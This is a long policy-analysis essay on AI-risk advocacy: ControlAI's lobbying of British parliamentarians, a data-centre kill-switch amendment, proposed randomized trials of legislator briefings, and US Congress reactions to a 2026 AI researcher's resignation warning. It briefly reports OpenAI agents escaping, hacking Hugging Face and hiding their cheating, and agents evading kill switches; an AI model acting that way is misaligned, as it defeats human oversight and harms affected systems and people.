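Without a control group, it is also hard to know how many signatories would have become concerned about superintelligence anyway. García Martínez acknowledges two outside influences: faked sexual images had made AI a pressing political subject, and AI was visibly improving. Politicians whom ControlAI had not met were also encountering ChatGPT, newspaper coverage and worried constituents.

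### The comparison with other campaigns

The assessment by lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to try to provide a benchmark. It calls ControlAI's outreach among the fastest and most resource-efficient in recent British political history, and recommends that donors give the group more money. Its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI could also comment on a draft. The authors declared this conflict of interest and asked readers for criticism.

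Their figures support the claim about speed better than the claim about efficiency. The last two columns below divide the number of supporters by the time taken, and then by the number of staff working on Parliament.

| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Parliamentary staff | Supporters per year | Per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | About 3 | 94 | 31 |
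| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | About 5.5 years | 1–2 | 45 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 | About 12 months | 3–5 | 87 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 118 | 6–12 |

ControlAI gained supporters about twice as fast as Zero Hour, but it had two or three times as many people working on Parliament, so the two campaigns gained supporters at about the same rate per person. The Big Ask gained supporters faster overall, but it only asked MPs to sign an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition that commits them to little. That campaign ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008.

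ControlAI had signed up a smaller share of parliamentarians than the roughly 8.9% given in the assessment. That figure seems to come from dividing all 125 signatories by the roughly 1,400 members of the two Westminster houses, but 32 of the signatories sit elsewhere. The 93 at Westminster would be about 6.6% of members there.

The paper's best argument is that the other campaigns had easier subjects. Parliament had passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency before Zero Hour began, and polls showed 61% support for an EU referendum before the People's Pledge. Hardly any politician had discussed extinction from superintelligence in 2024. That makes ControlAI's recruitment more impressive, but recruitment still measures persuasion, and a campaign for a false claim could recruit just as quickly if its advisers were skilled.

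### Debates, questions and a kill switch

ControlAI replies to such doubts that its supporters have gone on to do things that take more effort than signing. For example, peers held two debates on the subject in January 2026. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened the 29 January debate by asking what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence, and thanked ControlAI for its support.

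Other politicians questioned ministers about AI. One peer quoted the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, on AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (Westminster Brief). On 3 February another peer asked for an expert group on superintelligent AI. Lord Leong replied for the government that its AI Security Institute already tested models for self-replication and deception (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In May an MP asked whether voluntary commitments were enough to deal with existential risks. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, began his answer with existing rules on how people use AI and new powers over illegal content from chatbots (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2026).

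A former Defence Secretary has gone further in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, an article published by the defence think tank RUSI. The former minister recalls once thinking that nuclear war was the most dangerous threat to humanity. The article appeared as the former minister was retiring from Parliament, when Kuran's model suggests speaking out is easiest.

These acts are better evidence of commitment than a signature, but a few enthusiasts could have produced most of them. Judging the whole coalition would require checking how many of the 125 have since asked a question, given a speech or put their name to a proposal. ControlAI's help also makes the acts harder to interpret. A politician who reads out a question suggested by a campaign group has spent some time on the issue, but has shown little more understanding than one who signs the group's statement.

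Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has done the most. He called for regulation of superintelligence in December 2025 (Sobel, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). On 18 March 2026 he and other MPs proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment, usually called NC12 (new clause 12), had 11 co-sponsors: seven Labour, two Conservative, one from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru and one independent. Sobel drafted it with advice from ControlAI, and at least two of the co-sponsors, John McDonnell and Sir Desmond Swayne, had signed the group's statement.

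Sobel's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) would have allowed ministers to make regulations giving the government a kill switch for data centres and the AI systems in them. Ministers could have used it only if an AI system had caused or contributed to a breach or failure of important computer networks, and this carried a catastrophic risk. Data-centre operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and practise shutting down. The government would also have had to report every six months on what might cause such an emergency, including the development of "superintelligent AI" that could escape human oversight.

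Miotti said the amendment would also help if someone was developing superintelligence in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The text only partly supports this. It covers AI systems "used or deployed" by a data centre, defining those words as made available to many people in the UK or to essential services. A company still testing a dangerous system in private could argue that the shutdown power did not apply to it. The government's six-monthly reports would have covered such development, but reporting on a system would not shut it down.

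Only a small part of the amendment mentions superintelligence. The amendment also applied when criminals or foreign states used AI to attack a power grid, so a co-sponsor who had never thought about superintelligence might have supported it as a cyber security measure. However, an MP who found the words about superintelligence absurd would have had a reason not to co-sponsor it.

### What became of NC12

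The House of Commons debated the bill on 16 June 2026, with NC12 among more than a dozen proposed new clauses. In the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Sobel begins by mentioning his degree in information systems, then explains what data centres do and why it helps to have them in Britain, where the government can regulate them.

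MPs never voted on his amendment, NC12. They rejected three others, on reliance on foreign technology, hostile states and sharing data with countries that lack fair trials, by at least 84 votes each, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Commons then passed the bill without NC12 and sent it to the Lords. Computer Weekly had reported that the government did not endorse the kill switch, and adding one against the government's wishes would have been very hard.

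In early September, Kelly (2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*) reported that peers were still calling for emergency powers of this kind. On 8 September Sobel introduced a separate bill to ban the development of superintelligence in the UK, with fines or prison for offenders. ControlAI wrote the bill and announced it the day before (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026), so it was not a response to the Anthropic researcher's warning, which also appeared on 8 September. Backbenchers' bills very rarely become law without the government's support.

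Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes Sobel telling MPs that superintelligent AI would be "capable of improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down". He also said that AI could bring vast benefits and that nobody knew how to control superintelligence. He would score well on three of the five questions for coding a statement: terms, trade-offs and policy. A coder might give him half credit for the mechanism, because in those remarks he described what such a system could do but not why it would do so. His nine months on the same subject, through one defeat, are good evidence of commitment. It is harder to tell how much of the reasoning is his own, because a campaign group drafted his bill.

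### British policy by December 2026

The government moved some way towards the campaigners' position in October. Narayan told Parliament that the country must prepare for serious incidents in which AI systems "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He promised a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, and said the government could not rely solely on companies to assess the risks. On 19 October the government proposed its own AI amendment to the cyber bill, meant to help it find out how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The amendment would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers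 over foreign AI firms*).

Inspection and testing can help prevent a loss of control, but the October measures mainly address cyber attacks and don't ban anything. They also followed months of news about AI models that could break into computer systems. ControlAI may have helped bring them about, but the government already had other strong reasons to act.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham came closer to the campaign's language on 30 November, when he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to pursue an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. But *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, a December 2026 article in Business Quarter, reports that he wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill. So about two years after the first briefings, there was still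 no bill for the binding regulation that the 125 signatories had asked for.

Burnham's order of priorities could reflect a considered view. A country that banned superintelligence on its own would not be safe from one built abroad, and ControlAI itself wants a global prohibition. The same order would also suit a prime minister who wanted to sound concerned without upsetting AI companies. Observers could tell which explanation is right by watching what he does if the G20 talks stall.

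In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said at a security conference that losing control of advanced AI, particularly AGI, "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". His statement did not lead to a law, but ControlAI's advisers quoted it in their briefings.

Backbenchers may have been the wrong people to persuade, because in Parliament, as in Congress, a proposal needs the support of the people who control the legislative timetable. ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers, while the AI industry concentrated on ministers. In official records from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The count does not measure influence directly, since ministers have ordinary reasons to meet large employers and meetings with MPs are left out.

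### Experiments on officials

None of ControlAI's figures can separate the effect of a briefing from existing differences between officials who agree to one and those who don't. Researchers can do this by choosing at random which officials receive the information, because the two groups should then otherwise differ only by chance.

*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (Butler and Nickerson, 2011) reports an experiment with the New Mexico legislature. In 2008, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents of the state about the governor's spending proposals for a special summer session, and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinions.

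This is strong evidence that information can change votes, but the information was about what voters wanted, which every legislator has a reason to care about. If the finding applies to AI, ControlAI's opinion poll may have persuaded more parliamentarians than its account of scheming models. Because the advisers presented both in the same meeting, we can't tell from their results which one worked.

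Legislators also have to take in the information. Kalla and Porter (2021), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 legislators to look at a website showing their constituents' opinions. Only 11% did, and afterwards they were no better than the others at judging those opinions.

Research findings can change policy too. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, mayors were willing to pay for the results of policy studies and changed their beliefs after hearing them. They valued studies with larger samples more, which suggests they were weighing the evidence and not just agreeing with the researchers. In the second, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their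 taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

A briefing on AI might change beliefs as much as the Brazilian one did but lead to much less action. A mayor can send reminder letters without anyone else's agreement, and researchers have tested whether they work, whereas a legislator who wants to prevent superintelligence needs other people's agreement and has no tested way to do it. One British parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to complain, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do".

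*Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* (Lee, 2022) describes a national survey in which local and state policy-makers read established findings on three policy debates. Some findings suited Democrats and others suited Republicans. Officials moved towards the evidence in both cases, even when it challenged their party's usual view.

This is encouraging for anyone who briefs a sceptical legislator. But Lee measured opinions within the survey, so any change may have faded, and used findings that experts broadly accepted. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause extinction, so officials who defer to whichever expert they meet could be led in either direction. The lobbying results are also less encouraging. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer report that four field experiments on lobbying in two state legislatures found no effects.

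### A trial for Congress

A similar experiment could test whether a briefing makes members of Congress more likely to say something substantive about advanced AI. Researchers would first need to decide how many members to include. Suppose that 5% of unbriefed members would make such a statement within a year, and that the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 15%. The standard formula for the number in each group is

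*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.05 and *p*₂ is 0.15. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its power). The result is 7.84 × 0.175 / 0.01, or about 140 members in each group. Congress has 535 members, so a trial of 280 is possible in principle. It would require 140 briefings, the number García Martínez delivered in about a year and a half.

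Refusals would be the biggest practical problem. If only half of the members assigned to a briefing attended, the rise across the whole group would be from 5% to 10%, and the trial would need about 430 members in each group, which combined is far more than Congress has. Researchers could avoid this by first finding members who want a briefing, then choosing at random who gets it now and who waits a year. The results would apply only to willing members, but those are the only members an advocate can brief. ControlAI has so few staff in Washington that it must make most members wait anyway, so choosing the order at random would add little burden.

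Finding 280 willing members would still be hard for a group that met 18 in nine months. There are more than 7,000 state legislators, so a trial with them would be easier and could come first.

Briefed members might also tell colleagues what they had learned, as García Martínez says happened in Britain. If those colleagues were in the waiting group, the briefing would look less effective than it was. Researchers could reduce this problem by assigning whole state delegations together, but each group would then need about 200 members instead of 140. This assumes about ten members per delegation and a slight tendency for members of the same delegation to behave alike (a correlation of 0.05).

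The sample size needed also depends on the starting rate. If 30% of members were already making substantive statements, detecting a rise to 40% would take about 350 members in each group. A trial during a public alarm would therefore need more members than Congress has.

Without a strict definition of the outcome, the trial will only show that people repeat what they have just heard. A statement could count if the member makes it at least three months after the briefing and it either names a way people might lose control of AI or gives a reason to think they won't. Coders should not know which members were briefed, and should exclude any event or text that the briefers helped prepare. This definition counts informed sceptics as successes, whereas ControlAI's sign-up rate counts them as failures.

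With enough members, researchers could add a third group and have both a worried expert and a sceptical one brief it. If this group did as well on a later knowledge test as the group briefed only by an advocate, but fewer of its members signed a statement like ControlAI's, some of the signatures in the advocate-only group would have come from hearing only one side.

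## The alarm of September 2026

In September 2026 a warning from inside the AI industry reached all 535 members of Congress in the same week. A trial would have briefed members chosen at random and compared them with the rest, but here there was no unwarned group. Members' statements and actions before that week are a partial substitute, because they can separate those who already had a view from those who formed one quickly.

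### From a proposed ban to the election recess

More than a thousand OpenAI agents took part that summer in the escape that Lieu compared to finishing homework. They hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, and tried to hide that they were cheating. Sanders cited the attack when he announced his proposed ban on superintelligence on 3 September, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI.

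On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving the AI industry after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone before the decade is out. Solender reported that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity in the company. His post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

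Two researchers still at Anthropic supported him. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Common Dreams quotes Samuel Marks as saying that people with such beliefs went on building AI because of commercial incentives and a belief that less responsible developers would otherwise build it first.

The House was not in session that week, so members responded largely through posts and interviews. By Friday dozens had called for urgent action, most of them Democrats. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) says the response was broader than the response to earlier warnings from staff at the two companies, and drew in lawmakers who don't often engage forcefully in debates about AI. On Saturday Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours.

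Republican leaders did not support emergency regulation. Speaker Johnson told CNN on Sunday that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He suggested that Congress sit down with AI executives instead (eNCA, *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act*, 2026). On Monday President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. In another post that day, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). The House sat for a few days that week and then recessed for six weeks, until after the election.

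Johnson's argument doesn't depend on Coxon being wrong, because someone could accept the danger and still think that losing to China would be worse. Trump did dispute the danger, asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. That is a fair reason to suspect the companies' motives, but a weak reason to doubt Coxon, who had just given up his stake in one of them.

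### What members said

The table sorts some of the public reactions by their content. Several members belong in more than one row.

| Content | Member | Statement or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A measure, with part of a mechanism | Lieu (D) | Humans must be able to turn off "AI systems or agents that go rogue" |
| | Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | A vote on their testing bill, because AI agents had hacked public systems |
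| A measure alone | Casar (D) | Hearings, and a vote on the ban on superintelligence |
| | Gallego (D) | A bipartisan select committee on AI |
| General urgency | Olszewski (D) | "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency" |
| | Luna (R) | A special session on AI and the country's future |
| Caution | Moran (R) | "We need AI to flourish" |
| An attack on the other party | Morelle (D) | Republicans "should be ashamed" of doing nothing |

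Coxon had claimed that AI could kill everyone, but none of these statements includes an explanation of how. Lieu, Hawley and Blumenthal came closest to giving one. The two senators wrote to congressional leaders that the hacking incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do to computer networks. Such damage is a loss of control, but a senator could want protection from it without having any view on extinction.

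Moran's post shows why alarm is a poor measure of commitment. He had introduced the kill-switch bill with Lieu in July, so he had done more about the risk of losing control of AI than most of his colleagues. Yet he asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking", while Luna wanted a special session but proposed nothing beyond meeting. A program that scored the posts for alarm would rank Luna above Moran.

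Representative Greg Landsman said that fixing the national debt would take decades and enormous political courage, but that regulating AI was "so straightforward" because everyone wanted it, "including the industry". OpenAI had asked that week for mandatory national safety rules. But *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Brockman was also a major funder of Leading the Future, a political group that backed candidates who wanted light rules. Democrats themselves disagreed about whether to pause AI development or only make companies report dangers. Landsman may have meant only that some kind of rule would be popular, but if he meant that choosing the rule would be easy, he had not thought much about the trade-offs.

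Morelle's attack would have been just as useful in an election year whether or not he believed Coxon's warning. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, accused the Trump administration of "looking the other way" and demanded a classified briefing for all senators on testing of the most advanced models, China's access to chips, and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Of these, only the testing is close to what Coxon had warned about.

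### The ranking member who thought Coxon was wrong

A senior Democrat, the ranking member of a House committee, told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong. The lawmaker conceded that Congress needed "a better handle" on AI, but wanted a select committee to "do that work for me".

None of the Democrats whom Solender or eNCA quoted by name that week said anything similar. A Democrat who did so publicly would have contradicted Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, who was telling Congress to "act urgently", and would have sounded a little like Trump. Democrats in September 2026 were probably under pressure to hide their doubts. This reverses the most easily pictured case of Kuran's model, in which members hide a fear of superintelligence because colleagues would find it strange. Anonymity removed that pressure from the lawmaker, who could not win votes or credit with the remark.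 It is therefore better evidence of a real belief than most of what members said under their own names.

It is less clear what the lawmaker thought Coxon was wrong about. His post made a claim about what AI developers believe, which Hubinger and Marks had confirmed, and implied that the developers might be right. The lawmaker presumably doubted that implication, or perhaps only the date. Coxon had also helped doubters by telling CBS News, in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns*, that AI development "doesn't look that different" from "Terminator", a comparison that sceptics such as Obernolte use to dismiss the fear.

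The remark is evidence of a gap between private opinion and the party's public position. It doesn't show that this lawmaker was hypocritical, because nobody outside the conversation knows what, if anything, he or she said in public that week.

One remark also can't show how many others felt the same way. Suppose a share *p* of ranking members privately thought Coxon was wrong, and *n* ranking members spoke candidly to a reporter. The chance of finding at least one doubter is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. That is 88% if half were doubters and the reporter spoke to three members, and still 64% if only one in twenty were doubters and the reporter spoke to twenty. Either situation could easily have produced the same quote. Reporters also have good reason to quote a dissenter when everyone else is calling for action.

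But even one ranking member can matter a great deal. Ranking members usually become committee chairs when their party wins the House, and Democrats won it in November. From January, this lawmaker may be deciding which AI bills get a hearing while relying on someone else to understand them.

One of Jeffries's aides had built an AI tool called Caucus Pulse, which went through 114,647 social media posts in about six weeks and drafted lines for Jeffries to use. After Coxon's resignation, it produced a memo recommending "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill". It also recommended that Jeffries avoid echoing Coxon's concerns, because of the company's donations to Democrats. Jeffries's office told reporters that he had not known about the program and never used its material, and that the aide had been experimenting in a personal capacity, according to Mesa.

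If that is true, the memo is not evidence of Jeffries's beliefs, because its advice came from a language model predicting what would be politically prudent. But a human adviser with the same thought about donors would be unlikely to write it down, so the memo is a rare written example of a motive that observers usually have to guess at.

### What the timing can and cannot show

A serious bill takes more than three days to write, so members who answered Coxon by pointing to existing legislation must have been working on the subject earlier. The alarm gave them an audience for positions they already held. Lieu and Moran had their kill-switch bill, Trahan and Obernolte had the FRONTIER Act, and Hawley and Blumenthal had been promoting federal testing since 2025. Sanders and Casar had already announced their ban. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said on the television programme *The View*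 that he was working with Senate Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill about "catastrophic risks". Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while".

The lack of a bill is weaker evidence that a member's view is unconsidered. Olszewski offered no bill in his remark to Solender, but most members never write one about AI, and some of them may have worried about it for years. A fair test would compare what each member said about advanced AI in the months before 8 September with what they said in the week after. A member who had no earlier statements on record and used Coxon's phrases would probably be repeating Coxon.

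Some efforts that looked like reactions to the warning may have had other origins. On 14 September, news broke that Representatives Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, were founding an Innovators Caucus. Solender listed it among the bipartisan efforts that had appeared since the warnings. The caucus is for small AI businesses, though one of its goals is to start work on federal rules. Its founders had probably been planning it for more than six days.

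It is also hard to say how much of the response Coxon caused. Hawley and Blumenthal gave the hacking incidents as their reason for requesting a vote. On 16 September a coalition of advocacy groups cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents and multiple whistleblower accounts" in a letter to senators, published by ARI (2026). OpenAI was lobbying for national rules that same week, and cited its own rogue agents as a reason. The election was also approaching, eight weeks after Coxon's post.

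Coxon's post probably explains why so many members spoke on 9 and 10 September. By 4 September members already knew about the Hugging Face attack, Sanders had proposed his ban, and the election was only slightly further away, but there were not yet dozens of members demanding action. This comparison with the days before the post is rough because the Labor Day weekend fell in between, when politicians have other things to post about.

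Geoffrey Hinton and Jan Leike also gave warnings after leaving Google and OpenAI, but fewer members got involved, which suggests that a resignation was not enough by itself. Coxon's warning may have worked better because AI agents had just done something alarming, his colleagues confirmed what he said, voters were angry about data centres, or he phrased it more bluntly. More than one of these explanations could be true, and one episode isn't enough to tell how much each mattered.

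### What candidates said

Democrats used public unease about AI in the campaign, but many of their promises were about electricity and land. In Texas, James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, ran an advertisement that accused his opponent of "selling off Texas" to data centres and ended with the line "Made by humans, not AI". Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, went further towards regulating the technology itself. He called for an independent agency with the power to police AI companies, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

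On election day NBC News asked voters how much AI and data centres had influenced their choice for Congress. Nearly a quarter called the issue crucial and another third called it major, and those voters favoured Democrats by 64% to 34%, Mesa reports. Only 6% of voters had named AI among their top two issues in the poll earlier in the year, but the questions differ. People readily call an issue important when a pollster names it, even if they would not have thought of it themselves.

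NBC's question also combined AI with data centres, so a voter afraid of extinction and one afraid of a higher electricity bill could have given the same answer. Candidates could therefore benefit from worry about AI more safely by opposing data centres than by discussing superintelligence. Three in four voters didn't want a data centre in their community, and opposing one didn't require a candidate to explain how a computer might escape human control.

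Political groups linked to the AI industry also spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races. This gave candidates in those races a reason to choose their words about AI carefully, but the total doesn't show which of them did.

### Who was still speaking by December

Attention continued after the House left Washington. In late September Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on testing and using the most advanced AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*). New York City's council speaker, Julie Menin, invited Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October, where the council was considering its own AI bills (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

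In October Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, and other senior committee Democrats wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX. They asked about the companies' security practices and about cases in which AI tools had done things their designers did not intend. Sending a letter takes little effort, but they asked a precise question about loss of control when most members were campaigning on other things. By the standards for judging questions in hearings, the letter is better evidence of understanding than another call for urgency.

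| Member | In September | From October to early December |
|---|---|---|
| Casar | Called the warnings "an emergency" | Wanted AI executives to testify under oath |
| Trahan | Promoted the FRONTIER Act | Planned bills on independent testing and on companies' liability |
| Schumer | Demanded a classified briefing | Named the energy costs of data centres as a priority, then promised comprehensive AI legislation |
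| Jeffries | Told Congress to "act urgently" | Called Trump's voluntary safety pact with AI companies "entirely unenforceable" |

Members who had worked on AI before September were prominent among those still speaking after the election. Claims Journal named Casar, Trahan, Lofgren and Schumer in its account of Democratic plans, but not Olszewski, Morelle or Landsman. This is only weak evidence, since reporters covering AI bills tend to call the members who write them.

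By late November a different AI story was taking up members' time. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running list of the technology investigations that lawmakers have promised. Its newest entries, from 22 and 23 November, concern the chipmaker Nvidia, export controls and the return of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Gallego, who had proposed the select committee on AI in September, now wanted Congress to find out who had traded Nvidia shares before the announcement. These questions are about China and corruption, and a member can pursue them energetically without having any view on whether people will lose control of AI.

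The most specific statements after the election came from two senators during a contest for the Democratic leadership. In a letter on 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the candidates, Schumer and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He wrote that such systems might advance "beyond our ability to control them". Van Hollen answered with a plan to prohibit self-improvement that let AI agents evade kill switches, as Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. He also wanted to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment.

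Coxon had accused the companies of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence", but few of the reactions quoted in September addressed self-improvement. Ten weeks later, two senators were proposing a policy on it. They may have studied the argument in the meantime, or an aide or advocate may have supplied it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, was also urging Congress to act on automated AI research.

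Hickenlooper was candid about the politics. He called the next two years an "audition" for the Democrats and thought a committee on AI would help make them the party Americans trust. He had just won re-election, so he had little to gain personally from testing a new issue. Van Hollen had more to gain, because he was using AI to argue that the Senate under its existing leadership "moves like a glacier" and needed his colleagues' votes within days. Still, the mechanism both men named is real, and either could have appealed to colleagues with a vaguer promise.

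### What became of the select committee

The proposal for a special panel on AI lasted longer than most of the others from September, partly because people had different kinds of panel in mind. Lieu had privately suggested a bipartisan House committee to Democratic leaders. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for one in the Senate on 29 September (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026), and Hickenlooper did so in his November letter. Van Hollen preferred a joint committee of both chambers, as did the Center for American Progress in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*.

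Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer over Van Hollen in a secret ballot on 1 December, with 12 votes going to Van Hollen, according to Lee (2026), in *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer*. The result is weak evidence of how much support a joint committee had, because senators were choosing a leader, not an AI policy. Schumer's spokesperson had told Giella that Schumer was preparing an AI agenda with the incoming chairs of the existing committees. Those chairs have the most to lose from a joint committee, and some House members had already complained privately that it would intrude on their committees' work.

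In the House, Jeffries had not made up his mind in September. House Democrats chose Lieu for their new leadership team on 18 November, which put him in a good position to keep pressing Jeffries (Williams, *House Democrats Select New Leadership Team for 2027*, 2026). On 3 December Jeffries announced a task force on corruption (Democratic Leader Hakeem Jeffries, *SPEAKER-DESIGNATE JEFFRIES STATEMENT ANNOUNCING HOUSE DEMOCRATIC TASK FORCE*, 2026), but he had apparently still not announced a panel on AI. Both leaders had time to create one, since the new Congress doesn't convene until 3 January 2027.

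Support for a select committee is ambiguous evidence of how seriously a member takes advanced AI. Hickenlooper wanted the panel to have enough power and resources to help the Senate keep pace with the technology, while the anonymous ranking member wanted it so that other people would do the learning. The two would look identical in a list of supporters. If Congress creates the committee, observers could tell them apart by checking who asks for a seat and whether the chairs of other committees assign any of their own staff to follow its work.

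## From awareness to bills, votes and laws

By early December 2026, none of the bills that members had promoted during the September alarm had become law. Any bill that has not passed when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will die, though its sponsor can reintroduce it and start again. Members talk about advanced AI far more than they did in 2023, but Congress has passed very little about it. Political scientists disagree about whether better-informed members would have passed more.

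### Three accounts of how attention becomes policy

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews with people who worked on federal health and transport policy. Kingdon concluded that a new law needs a problem that officials recognise, a workable proposal, and favourable politics, such as a new majority or a change in the public mood. These develop mostly independently, and when they coincide, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly. On this account, an AI disaster would help members who already had a bill much more than those who started writing one afterwards, so awareness would matter most before the disaster, when hardly anyone is asking for a bill.

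*Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones (1993), argues that Congress can attend to only a few subjects at once. It leaves the rest to small groups of specialists, officials and companies, who tend to share a favorable view of the industry, and policy changes little for years. If that view becomes negative, other committees and agencies claim authority over the subject, and policy can change abruptly. This happened with nuclear power, which Americans first saw as a source of cheap electricity and later as a danger. For AI, the theory predicts years in which warnings seem to have no effect, followed by a burst of law-making. It also predicts disputes between committees, such as the one over a select committee on AI.

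Other scholars think members' knowledge matters much less. Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argue in *Setting the Agenda* (2005) that the majority party in the House blocks votes on bills that would divide it. Most members could understand the risk of losing control of AI, want a law to prevent it, and still never get to vote on one. Lobbyists can also keep a bill from a vote by persuading the few people who control the timetable. If this is right, AI policy will change when the leaders or their interests change, whatever other members have learned.

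All three accounts predict that nothing will happen in most years, so the failure of one AI bill doesn't support one account over the others. The Senate talks between Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune are more informative. On 10 September, people familiar with the talks called the senators' bill the only realistic chance of a safety law before the election, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) described a "duty of care" that would make developers design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of certain models, with a role for the federal courts. The draft would override state AI laws too, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe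 models* (Stan, 2026).

By 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the midterms. On 29 September the talks were at a standstill. Cruz told Semafor that the two parties had not agreed on a bill (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Any markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, would have to wait for the weeks between the election and the new Congress, and Cruz said he was "frustrated by that".

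Kingdon's theory explains part of this, since the negotiators had no finished text when the window opened. But Hawley and Blumenthal did, and their bill had been waiting for almost a year in the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. An alarming event and a ready proposal were not enough without the support of the people who set the agenda. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who chairs one of the committee's subcommittees, cosponsored the bill. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that her support might be enough to get it considered, unless the AI industry's opposition stopped it.

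Leaders' opposition can't be the whole explanation either. It fits what happened in the House, where Speaker Johnson refused to hurry, but the Senate majority leader was one of the negotiators.

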